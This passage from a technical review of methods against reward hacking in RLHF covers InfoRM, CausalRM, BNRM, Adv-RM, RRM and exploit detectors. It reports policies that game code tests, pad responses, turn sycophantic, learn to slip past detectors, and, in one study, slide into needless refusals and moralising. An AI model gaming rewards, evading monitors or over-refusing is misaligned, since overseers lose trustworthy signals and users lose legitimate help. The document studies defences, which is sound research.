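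The distance has the same form as the uncertainty U that Zhang and colleagues calculate from the reward model's training data. Miao and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic reward if the score is linear in S and the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from the reference policy. But the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so their representations are probably correlated, and the penalty, like U, can understate the uncertainty.

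The distance also provides an alarm. If the reference responses are normally distributed in the representation, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as S has dimensions. Each response then has a p-value, the probability that a reference response would lie at least as far from the mean. The alarm is the share of the policy's responses with p below 0.01, which should be about 1% for the reference policy.

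This threshold is D = 3.0 in two dimensions and about 13.0 in 128 dimensions, where a typical reference response already has a D of about 11.3. A 128-dimensional response that is five standard deviations from the mean in one direction and ordinary in the other 127 would usually fall below the threshold. Miao and colleagues apply a further mapping to the representation to make exploits stand out, which may reduce this problem.

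### Results of the distance penalty

The 2025 experiments trained four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on equal numbers of helpful and harmless prompts. With InfoRM alone, response quality stayed stable on helpful prompts but still declined late in training on harmless ones. Adding the penalty largely prevented this decline. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses as judged by GPT-4.

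| Policy model | InfoRM against standard with KL penalty, harmless | InfoRM with distance penalty against standard with KL penalty, harmless | InfoRM with distance penalty against InfoRM with KL penalty, harmless | The same comparison, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6 / 29.5 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 34.6 / 20.2 | 33.3 / 39.5 / 27.2 | 50.7 / 33.4 / 15.9 |
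| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 / 32.5 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 39.0 / 27.1 | 31.6 / 40.9 / 27.5 | 51.2 / 31.8 / 17.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1 / 47.6 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 39.1 / 18.8 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 | 62.4 / 20.8 / 16.8 |

For Qwen2.5 and Llama3, InfoRM alone did worse on harmless prompts than a standard reward model with a KL penalty, so compression did not replace a limit on how far the policy moves. The type of limit added to InfoRM mattered little, as the distance penalty beat the KL penalty by only 4 to 6 points.

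The distance penalty led by 34 to 46 points on helpful prompts. Miao and colleagues explain that a KL penalty restricts the choice of every token, whereas the distance penalty allows any wording that keeps the representation in the usual range. The KL penalty may also have been too strong for these prompts, because for Llama2 and Llama3 the standard reward model did worse on them against InfoRM with the KL penalty than without it.

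The outlier pattern held for all four models on fifteen datasets. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as exploits appeared, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop. InfoRM kept the share low throughout, both with and without the distance penalty. This is weak evidence that the penalty works, because the penalty directly reduces the distance used to identify outliers.

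Both the penalty and the alarm also depend on exploits looking unusual, so they could miss a slightly padded answer. GPT-4's instructions focused on conspicuous failures, so the match with outliers probably looks better than it would for subtler failures.

### Spurious features that predict the label

The objective rewards S for predicting the label, whatever information it uses to do so, although Miao and colleagues describe the bottleneck as a filter that removes information irrelevant to human preference. If labellers tend to choose longer responses, length predicts their choices and is worth encoding.

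In a simple case, the bottleneck does not reduce the weight of length relative to quality. Suppose quality and length are independent, normally distributed features with equal variance, and people's choices depend on quality + 0.5 · length. The label depends on the two features only through this sum, so the most efficient representation is the sum plus noise. A higher β adds more noise, but length keeps half the weight of quality.

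As evidence that InfoRM filters out length bias, Miao and colleagues report that policies trained with it wrote much shorter responses than policies trained with a standard reward model. The distance penalty shortened them further. But response length is an indirect measure of what the reward model rewards. Repetition is a common exploit, so any method that prevents it will also shorten responses. A more direct test would vary a response's length while keeping its content fixed, and measure how the score changes.

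Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, then trained reward models on the modified data. When only one response in a pair began with the phrase, it was the chosen one about 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected responses, so it no longer helped identify the chosen one. The table shows how far accuracy fell compared with reward models trained on the original data.

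| Reward model | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.4 points | 5.8 points |
| InfoRM | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |
| CausalRM | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |

InfoRM did better than the simple case predicts, but it did not remove the effect of the phrase. Its advantage may come from the penalty on large means. A standard reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening the score gap that the phrase creates, whereas widening the gap increases InfoRM's penalty.

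Compression can also discard features that matter later. Yang and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model that solved 66.9% of the familiar test problems before reinforcement learning. Training against InfoRM lowered this to 48.0%, while training against a standard reward model raised it to 67.8%. The InfoRM policy often wrote incomplete solutions without a final answer in the required format.

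The preference pairs may explain this failure. Each pair contrasted a correct solution with an incorrect one. If nearly all the solutions were complete, completeness did not help predict the label, so the bottleneck could discard it. The policy could then leave solutions unfinished without losing reward. Length is another possible cause, since the standard reward model and InfoRM both tended to give longer correct solutions lower scores. Yang and colleagues also used the settings that Miao and colleagues had found best for dialogue (β = 0.1 with 128 numbers), and less compression might have worked better for maths.

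### CausalRM

Yang and colleagues designed CausalRM to separate the features that cause people's preferences from those that only correlate with them. It divides the language model's representation of a response into a causal vector of 128 numbers, which is the only input to the reward, and a non-causal vector of 512 numbers, which should hold features such as length and style.

Several training objectives create this division. The usual preference loss trains the causal list to predict the label, and a KL penalty compresses both lists. A reconstruction loss requires the two lists together to preserve the original representation, which prevents the encoder from discarding information that doesn't help predict the label. A small additional network, the adversary, learns to predict the preference from the non-causal list. Training reverses the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder,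 so the encoder learns to remove the information the adversary uses from that list.

These objectives also cannot identify causes from the preference labels alone. If length predicts people's choices, leaving it in the non-causal list helps the adversary. The reconstruction loss still requires one of the lists to preserve length, so the objectives favor moving it into the causal list, where it affects the reward. The method should work best for features with little relation to the label.

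CausalRM nevertheless lost the least accuracy in the test with the planted phrase. Yang and colleagues also grouped correct maths solutions by length and calculated the average reward in each group. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while those of the other reward models varied much more. This measure depends on the scale of each model's rewards, so the comparison is fair only if the scales are similar.

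After PPO on maths, the CausalRM policy solved 74.0% of the familiar problems, compared with 72.5% for GoalRM, an earlier method that trains the representation to distinguish good responses from bad ones. The CausalRM policy's accuracy followed the proxy reward throughout training, whereas accuracy under the other reward models declined to varying degrees. In dialogue on familiar data, the language model Qwen3-Max judged the CausalRM policy better than the InfoRM policy in 45.5% of comparisons and worse in 16.9%.

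CausalRM differs from InfoRM in more than its second list. Its KL penalty has a weight of 0.001, a hundredth of InfoRM's, so its causal list can hold far more information. Some of CausalRM's advantage, especially in maths, may come from this weaker compression rather than from the second list.

### The Bayesian non-negative reward model

Duan and colleagues instead represent a response by many separate factors, each of which is zero or positive. Their Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) calculates the reward as

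r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K,

where θ_k is the strength of factor k in the response and Φ_k is its weight, which is the same for all responses. Both come from probability distributions that the model learns, and a KL penalty pulls these towards a prior that favours values near zero. The aim is for each response to activate only a few factors, and for factors that mislead the reward model to receive weights near zero.

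Suppose one factor measures relevant detail and another measures length. A concise answer has strengths of 1.5 for detail and 0.5 for length, and a padded answer has 1.0 and 3.0. If both factors have a weight of 1, the padded answer scores higher, 4.0 to 2.0. If the weight of length falls to zero, the concise answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.0.

Whether that weight falls depends on the data. If longer responses win more often in training, a positive weight on length lowers the preference loss. The KL penalty counters this only weakly because its coefficient in the main experiments is 0.00001. The restriction to non-negative values may therefore matter more than the prior. It prevents the model from cancelling one factor with another, which should make each factor easier to interpret. Duan and colleagues found that some kinds of factor, such as refusals of unsafe requests, reappeared across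 training runs.

The main evidence comes from the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.488 under a standard reward model and 0.123 under BNRM. This correlation measures the reward model directly, unlike the length of a policy's responses.

Duan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO. Two human experts preferred its responses in 51% of comparisons and the starting model's in 31%. This shows an improvement over no reinforcement learning, but it does not test whether BNRM allows more optimisation than a standard reward model. In a best-of-n test, which addresses that question more directly, the gold reward eventually declined with the standard reward model but not with BNRM.

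Even so, reducing the correlation with length raised accuracy on the hard comparisons only from 33.6% to about 36.3%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. BNRM still preferred the worse response in most of these pairs, perhaps because of its formatting or other features that the correlation with length does not measure.

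## Retraining on responses found by an attacking policy: Adv-RM

InfoRM, CausalRM and BNRM change how a reward model learns from existing preference pairs, while Adv-RM adds new pairs. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a second policy, the attacker, to find bad responses that a reward model scores highly. They then retrain the reward model with those responses marked as rejected.

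Amodei and colleagues proposed something similar in 2016, but with people labelling what the search found. Adv-RM uses a second reward model instead.

### Training the attacker

Let r₁ be the score from the target, the reward model under attack, and r₂ the score from the second reward model. Bukharin and colleagues rescale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker starts as a copy of the reference policy and trains by reinforcement learning to maximise

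r₁ − λ·r₂, if r₁ is above the reference policy's average for that prompt,

r₁ − C, otherwise.

The constant C is large (25 in the experiments), so the attacker gains nothing from responses that the target already scores poorly. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. The table uses λ = 10 and a reference average of 0 to show why λ has to be well above 1.

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ − r₂ | Attacker's reward |
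|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models score it highly | 5 | 2 | 3 | −15 |
| Only the target scores it above average | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 |
| Both models score it poorly | −1 | −4 | 3 | −26 |

The models disagree by three points in every row, but only the second response is likely to be a bad one that the target scores too highly. An attacker trained to maximise disagreement alone could learn to produce responses like the first, where the models differ only about how good the response is.

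In a test with simulated preferences, the target and the second model were both 8-billion-parameter Llama models, trained on the same data in different orders. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. An attack counted as successful if the target scored the response above the reference average while the response's gold reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker succeeded on 93% of its training prompts and on all the test prompts. With equal weights on the two scores, the attacker's success rate on the training prompts fell to 16%, and without the condition on r₁ it fell to zero.

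A policy trained normally against the target, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, met the same standard on only 3% of the training prompts. Its responses were often still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. The attacker therefore does not simply speed up ordinary overoptimisation. At λ = 10, lowering r₂ by one point increases the attacker's reward ten times as much as raising r₁ by one point, so its training mostly favours responses that r₂ scores low, whereas ordinary training favours responses that the target scores high. Retraining on the attacker's responses helps ordinary training only if what the reward model learns from them also applies to the responses an ordinary policy produces.

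### From attacks to preference pairs

Each round of Adv-RM turns the attacker's responses into training data as follows:

1. Keep a response if the target scores it above the reference average and its value of r₁ − λ·r₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the reference policy's responses.
2. Pair it, as the rejected response, with a response from the reference policy that the target scores above average. The target currently ranks every one of these pairs the wrong way round.
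3. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. Train a new attacker against the new reward model and repeat.

Nobody labels the new pairs, so the method assumes that a response with a very low score from the second model is worse than an ordinary answer. To check this, Bukharin and colleagues attacked three strong public reward models and asked four people to compare the attacker's responses with ordinary ones, using 50 pairs for each target. The people judged the attacker's response worse in 100% of pairs for the 27-billion-parameter target, 83% for the 70-billion-parameter target and 79% for the 340-billion-parameter target. Language models were less consistent judges. Llama 405B agreed in only 24% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter target, perhaps because some of the responses fooled it too.

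On these figures, up to a fifth of the automatic labels may be wrong or unjustified. That is no worse than ordinary preference data, since human labellers often disagree, but the errors here are less random. If the second model underrates some kind of good response, such as a correct one-word answer, the attacking policy will learn to produce such responses, and retraining will teach the new reward model to score them low.

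Most of the responses that fooled the three public models had obvious defects, and each model had its own weakness. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, as one would expect from a search that depends on two models disagreeing.

### What disagreement says about quality

Pessimistic ensembles also rely on disagreement, but they subtract a penalty for it from every response's score throughout training. Bukharin and colleagues question that use. They measured the correlation between r₁ − λ·r₂, which they treat as the uncertainty, and the gold reward. It was −0.05 on the reference policy's responses and −0.70 on the attacker's, although the target's scores were similar in the two sets. Large disagreement was a good indicator of a bad response, but the small disagreements among ordinary responses were almost no help in predicting quality.

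Penalizing disagreement on every response can then do harm. Suppose two reward models score one ordinary answer 0.9 and 0.5, and another 0.6 and 0.6. The first answer has the higher mean, 0.7 against 0.6. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the first answer to 0.5 and leaves the second at 0.6, so the ranking reverses because of a disagreement that has little to do with quality. Adv-RM uses disagreement only where it is extreme, and only to choose training examples. The policy later trains against a single score with no penalty.

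The correlation of −0.05 is weaker evidence against a constant penalty than it looks, however, because it was calculated from a signed difference, while an ensemble penalty depends on the size of the gap. Two reward models that differ only in the order of their training data are interchangeable, so with equal weights, r₁ − r₂ would have a correlation of about zero with quality even if a large gap in either direction marked a bad response. With λ near 10, the measure would be mostly r₂ with its sign reversed, and −0.05 would mean that the second model was almost useless on ordinary responses. Better evidence comes from training policies with each method.

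### Effects on policy training

Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against a standard reward model, two kinds of ensemble and a reward model retrained with Adv-RM. One ensemble used the mean score, and the other subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. With simulated preferences, the gold reward of the policy trained against the standard reward model peaked after about 50 steps. Adv-RM raised the peak only slightly, but gold reward declined little afterwards, and Adv-RM did at least as well as both ensembles. Responses also grew little in length, which is surprising because reward models tend to share a bias toward longer responses.

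In the experiments with human preference data, two language models and a larger reward model judged the policies on 128 held-out prompts. Policies could be usefully trained for two to three times as many steps with Adv-RM as with the standard reward model, and training was more stable than with either ensemble.

The improvement differs from the one Gao and colleagues found with larger reward models, where the later peak was also higher. Adv-RM may remove bad responses from the top of the ranking without making the reward model much better at telling good responses apart. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which fits this explanation. Steps are also an imperfect measure of optimisation, because with a reward model that moves the policy less at each step, quality would peak after more steps even if it peaked at the same KL divergence.

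Retraining the reward model on about 1,000 new pairs gave the best policies, and using more made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacker's responses are too alike, so the reward model overfits to them. The attack stopped working after two rounds, and further rounds barely improved the policy.

The whole process takes three times as much computation as standard RLHF. Training one 8-billion-parameter reward model and one policy takes 224 hours on A100 graphics processors, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round adds 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for the new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672. This does not include training the second reward model, if the developer doesn't already have one. By the same figures, an ensemble of five reward models would take 352 hours, plus the time needed to score every response five times while the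 policy trains.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

A cheaper way to obtain rejected responses is to take them from elsewhere in the same dataset. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, pair each prompt with responses written for other prompts, and label the new pairs by rule:

- A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one, even if the labellers originally rejected it.
- Two borrowed responses tie.

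The new pairs are meant to stop the reward model from relying on features unrelated to the prompt. In the original data, the chosen response was the longer one about 60% of the time. In the new pairs, a long, carefully formatted answer to a different question is rejected in favor of a short answer to the right one, so length and formatting predict the label less well. The rules assume that the rejected responses are at least acceptable answers to their own prompts, which is usually true because a language model wrote them for those prompts.

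Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs. Borrowing can produce 14 new pairs for each original one, but most of them are too easy for the reward model to learn anything from. The researchers therefore scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, for a total of 2.4 million training examples. They used these to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two responses directly. The win rates in the table are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length.

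| Measure | Standard reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average accuracy | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, hard chat comparisons | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Win rate, best of 8 | 36.9% | 47.7% |
| Win rate, best of 64 | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| Win rate, policy trained with DPO | 33.5% | 52.5% |

Going from 8 candidates to 64 added 3.6 points with the standard reward model and 15.1 with RRM, so further optimisation helped much more with RRM. RRM also shortened the best-of-64 responses from an average of 2,992 characters to 1,770. But best-of-64 has a KL divergence of only 3.2 nats, and the effects of optimisation beyond that were not measured with a gold reward model.

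Liu and colleagues also claim to prove that the new pairs entirely remove the influence of such features. This claim is too strong, because the original pairs remain in the data. A reward model could learn to check first whether a response answers the prompt, and then to prefer the longer of two responses that do. That rule would fit all the new pairs and still reward padding.

Bukharin and colleagues found RRM a strong competitor, but policy training was more stable with Adv-RM. Part of the reason may be that RRM's borrowed responses are easy to recognise. In the test with simulated preferences, none of them met the standard for a successful attack, whereas Adv-RM adds only pairs that the reward model currently gets wrong. The two methods can be combined, and a developer who lacks the resources to train an attacking policy can still use RRM.

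### Errors that the search cannot find

Like an ensemble, Adv-RM misses the errors that its reward models share, and its search even steers away from them. If both models score a padded answer at 3, the attacker's reward at λ = 10 is −27, far below the −4.5 for an ordinary answer that both score at 0.5. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, also cite shared training biases to explain a result in which Adv-RM left a policy sycophantic in 48% of cases, compared with 36% for a trained detector.

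A second reward model is unnecessary when there is another way to tell a bad response from a good one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies the idea to reward models that check mathematical solutions one step at a time. An attacker rewrites a correct step, and a program checks whether the result is still correct by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. The attacker gets 1 point for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for one that it catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct.

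Training alternates between the attacker and the checker, with five updates each, instead of starting a new checker from scratch. Half of the checker's examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the attacker, so the checker continues to train on older attacks. Juneja and colleagues then used the checker as the reward for training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy with GRPO. The policy's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 83.0% with the strongest earlier checker and 80.0% with a reward based only on the final answer.

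The checker still accepted some solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions did not hold. Juneja and colleagues think the attacker could rarely produce such errors, so the checker never learned to catch them. Most tasks also have no reference solution to compare with. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang instead use the reward model's own scores to steer a language model towards responses that the reward model misjudges.

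### Resistance to other attackers

Bukharin and colleagues' attack stops working after two rounds, but the reward model might still fail against a different attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested how far protection against one kind of attack carries over to others. It studied reward models together with the models search engines use to find and rank passages, because they all score text and all fail in the same way, by scoring a worse text above a better one.

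Their training needs neither an attacking policy nor a second reward model. It makes a small change to a response that should not improve it, such as a misspelling or an irrelevant sentence, and adds a penalty to the loss whenever the score goes up:

w · max(0, r(changed) − r(original))²,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. A combined version mixes several kinds of change and also perturbs the numerical representation of the words.

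Tamber and colleagues tested 3-billion-parameter reward models on 100 prompts. The table below gives the success rate of each attack. In the first three attacks, a search edited a rejected response until it outscored the chosen one or the search reached 512 steps. The last attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and succeeded if the score rose.

| Attack | Standard | Trained on token swaps | Trained on inserted sentences | Combined |
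|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 93.3% | 73.7% | 85.0% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps chosen using the model's gradients | 95.3% | 68.3% | 92.0% | 64.7% |
| Word swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Training on one kind of change protected best against that change and less against others. For the ranking models, training on inserted sentences made some word-level attacks easier. Combined training was the most reliable. It raised the average number of steps needed for word swaps proposed by a language model from 49 to 83, but these attacks still succeeded almost every time. Any claim of robustness depends on how long the attack is allowed to search, since Tamber and colleagues found that a defence looked much stronger when they gave the attack fewer steps.

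Larger reward models were not reliably safer either. Among three published models from one family, trained on 26 million preference pairs, the 3-billion-parameter model generally resisted edits better than the 1-billion and 8-billion models, and inserted sentences fooled the 8-billion model most often. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation by an ordinary policy, so a model that withstands such optimisation may not also resist edits. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model that ranked first on a leading benchmark could still score optimised nonsense above good reference answers.

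Partial protection may still be useful in RLHF, because the training does not search for every possible way to exploit the reward model. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies against a standard reward model and against versions with combined adversarial training. The policies trained against the adversarial versions stayed closer to the reference policy, as measured by KL divergence per token. When a language model compared responses to 1,774 prompts, it preferred those from these policies in about 46% of cases and those from the standard policies in 39% to 43%.

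These results show that the adversarial reward models are better, but not clearly that they delay overoptimisation. They led the standard reward model by about 4 points at a KL penalty of β = 0.01 and by 6 to 7 points at β = 0.02. If their main benefit were resistance to exploitation, the lead should have been larger under the weaker penalty, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. Judged against the model before RLHF, the standard reward model also gave better policies at β = 0.01 than at β = 0.02. This suggests that neither run had gone far past its peak.

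## Training a detector against an exploiting policy: Adversarial Reward Auditing

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), by Beigi and colleagues, uses successful attacks to train a separate detector and leaves the reward model unchanged, whereas Adv-RM uses them to retrain the reward model. In the first stage, an attacking policy (the "Hacker") learns to earn undeserved reward, while a small classifier (the "Auditor") learns to recognise its exploits. In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward model's score, which the Auditor scales down wherever it detects a likely exploit.

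### The attacker and the detector

The detector reads the reward model's hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers that may reveal an exploit the single reward score does not. It has 25 to 50 million parameters and outputs A, its estimate of the probability that a response is genuine.

The attacker trains with PPO to maximise

R + λ · log A,

where R is the proxy reward and λ is 0.5, with a KL penalty of 0.1. The second term costs the attacker 0.05 points when A is 0.9 and 1.15 points when A is 0.1, so the attacker looks for responses that score highly and also get past the detector. It makes five updates for each update of the detector, which also trains on up to 1,000 stored examples from earlier in the contest.

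### How exploits are labelled

A rule labels the detector's training examples as genuine or exploitative. Each pair in the preference data gives a direction in the reward model's representation, from the rejected response to the preferred one. A response from the attacker counts as an exploit if it earns excess reward by moving in a direction unlike the human-preferred one.

The table shows how this can succeed or fail, using an invented representation with one number each for accuracy, length and clarity. A cosine near 1 means two directions are nearly the same, and one near 0 means they are unrelated.

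| Human-preferred direction | Attacker's direction | Cosine | Label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1, 0), more accurate | (0.1, 3, 0), padded | 0.13 | Exploit | Yes |
| (0.2, 1, 0), mostly longer | (0.1, 3, 0), padded | 0.99 | Genuine | No |
| (1, 0.1, 0), more accurate | (0, 0, 2), clearer | 0.00 | Exploit | No |

The error in the second row is more serious. If people chose a response largely for its length, padding a response moves it in the direction they preferred, and the detector learns to accept padding. Unlike Adv-RM, the rule doesn't need a second reward model, but any bias in the preference data carries over to it.

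The third row can occur because a response can be better in many ways, but a single pair shows only one or two of them. The idea of a preference as a direction comes from *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which looked for many directions across 550,000 pairs rather than one for each pair. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, an ordinary single score ranked 69.0% of the humour comparisons correctly, while the best of the 100 leading directions ranked 96.4% correctly. Luo and colleagues chose that direction using the test results, which inflates its accuracy, but that alone can't explain a gain of 27 points. A funnier answer could therefore move in a direction that people value but that its own pair does not show.

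### Scaling the reward

In the second stage, the policy receives

R · A^γ,

where γ sets how severely the detector's doubts reduce the reward. Beigi and colleagues used γ = 2 for sycophancy and excess length, and γ = 3 for code that games its tests. Suppose two answers both have a proxy reward of 0.9.

| Detector's score A | Reward at γ = 2 | Reward at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |

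The suspected exploit loses almost all of its reward. A mediocre answer with R = 0.3 and A = 0.9 now receives 0.24 at γ = 2, about 27 times as much as the exploit.

Beigi and colleagues tested the detector on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with proxy rewards above 0.85. Its scores averaged 0.82 for the genuine answers and 0.19 for the exploits, a gap of 0.63. When GPT-4 judged the same responses from their text, the gap was 0.44. At γ = 2, a genuine answer with the average score loses about a third of its reward.

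Multiplication has the wrong effect when the raw reward is negative. A response with R = −2 receives −1.62 if A is 0.9 but −0.02 if A is 0.1, so it scores higher if it looks like an exploit. Many reward models produce negative scores because their zero point is arbitrary.

Adding a constant to make every score positive creates another problem, because the arbitrary size of the constant changes how much the detector matters relative to the reward model. Suppose one answer has R = 2 and A = 0.8, and another has R = 1 and A = 0.9. At γ = 2 they earn 1.28 and 0.81. If the developer first adds 10 to both scores, they earn 7.68 and 8.91, which reverses their order. Applying a sigmoid to the centred reward would keep every reward positive and fix the scale. The rewards in the detection test averaged about 0.9, which is consistent with a scale from 0 to 1, where negative rewards do not arise.

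The gate also works less well with GRPO. Suppose a group contains three failed answers with R = 0.05 and A = 0.9, and an exploit with R = 0.9 and A = 0.4. At γ = 2, the gated reward is 0.04 for each failure and 0.14 for the exploit. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the exploit's advantage is 1.73, the same as it would be without the detector.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, analyse this problem for exploits caught by a reliable but expensive check. If caught exploits receive the same reward as ordinary failures, every response in a group of exploits and failures has the same reward, so training neither reinforces nor suppresses the exploits. Li and colleagues instead give a caught exploit 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b the reward for failing. In their programming experiment, this was −2.5 instead of 0.5. Exploits fell from about a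 quarter of responses to nearly zero within about ten steps when the checks went first to the groups with the fewest passing answers. Multiplying a positive reward by A^γ can't produce such a penalty, because the result is never negative.

### Comparison with other defences

Beigi and colleagues compared the defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows how much of the rise in sycophancy under plain PPO each defence prevented.

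| Method | Sycophancy | Share of the rise prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | |
| Plain PPO | 67.6% | |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 41% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 53% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 60% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 71% |
| Reward model retrained on ARA's exploits | 43.1% | 73% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 93% |

The retrained reward model is the most informative baseline because it separates the benefit of the exploits from that of the detector. It was trained on the same attacks as ARA, but its only output is a single score. Retraining cut sycophancy by 24.5 points and ARA cut it by 31.2, so the exploits alone could account for almost four fifths of ARA's improvement. The separate detector reduced sycophancy by a further 6.7 points.

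ARA's policy reached 78.6% on helpfulness. On programming tasks, it gamed the tests in 18.4% of solutions and solved 38.4% of problems on hidden tests at the first attempt. An earlier version of the experiments, on Llama-2-7B, shows how these measures compare across methods:

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Solved on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.2% | 41.3% | 4.2% | 28.5% |
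| Plain PPO | 72.4% | 76.8% | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| KL penalty | 58.3% | 68.2% | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Ensemble | 52.8% | 64.6% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| InfoRM | 47.2% | 62.1% | 39.8% | 33.1% |
| ARA | 38.4% | 77.2% | 19.6% | 35.8% |

The other defences lost 8 to 15 points of the helpfulness that PPO gained, while ARA kept all of it. On code, ARA cut gaming by two thirds relative to PPO, but gaming was still more than four times as common as before training. ARA's solve rate was only 1.6 points higher than plain PPO's.

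Beigi and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves, so the ranking depends on how well they set each one up. For instance, the Llama-2 ensemble averaged its members' scores without penalising disagreement. ARA's result is also sensitive to its settings. Sycophancy rose from 36.4% to 43.0% when the attacker put less weight on evading the detector (λ = 0.1). It rose to 40.6% when the detector trained with only an ordinary classification loss, without an added term that pushes genuine and exploitative responses apart, and to 42.5% when that term was poorly weighted. A less carefully tuned ARA would have been roughly level with InfoRM and the retrained reward model. The large gap on code gaming is harder to attribute to tuning, since the worst setting of the detector's loss gave 35.0%, still below InfoRM's 39.8% on the older model.

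### A frozen detector in longer training

Beigi and colleagues stop updating the detector before the second stage. They argue that a detector trained against a deliberate attacker can withstand milder, ordinary optimisation. But the second-stage policy also gets more reward by raising A. The next table compares what the attacker and the policy gain from making an exploit look slightly more genuine, for a response with R = 0.9 and γ = 2.

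| Increase in A | Attacker's gain | Policy's gain |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| From 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| From 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The argument holds for obvious exploits, because the policy gains almost nothing from disguising them slightly better and so has little reason to start. For exploits that the detector already partly accepts, the policy has at least as much incentive as the attacker to improve the disguise. The policy also trains with half the attacker's KL penalty (0.05 versus 0.1), though at half the learning rate.

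In one of the paper's tests, the attacker's yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44 when it trained directly on the gated reward R · A^γ. Optimising the gated reward therefore finds fewer exploits than the attack does, but it still finds many.

Detectors in other experiments have failed under ordinary reinforcement learning, without any attacker. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalised a 4-billion-parameter policy whenever a detector flagged its response. A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it kept working during training. Simulated detectors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for a policy to learn.

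Wong and colleagues trained detectors on the policy's own activations, which the policy eventually learned to change. ARA's detector reads a frozen reward model, so the policy can influence it only through the text it writes. But the policies in Wong and colleagues' experiments first evaded the detectors by using exploits that the detectors already missed, and a policy could do the same against ARA. ARA's detector should miss fewer exploits, since it was trained against an attacker on the same task.

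The closest long-run evidence comes from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), by Fel, Kowal and colleagues. They measured the harmfulness of a policy's answers with a frozen copy of the starting model and used that measurement as the only reward, alongside a penalty for drifting from a teacher model. Within 50 updates, harmfulness on a benchmark of dangerous requests fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, while the policies still answered at least 80% of safe requests that sounded dangerous.

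Fel and colleagues then continued training, to 400 updates for a Mistral policy and 1,000 for a Llama policy. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01, and a separate probe on the policy's activations still distinguished harmful answers from safe ones about as well as before. But checking only the detector would not have revealed that the policies now responded to dangerous requests with long moralising monologues or strings of refusals, and answered only 40% and 58% of the safe requests.

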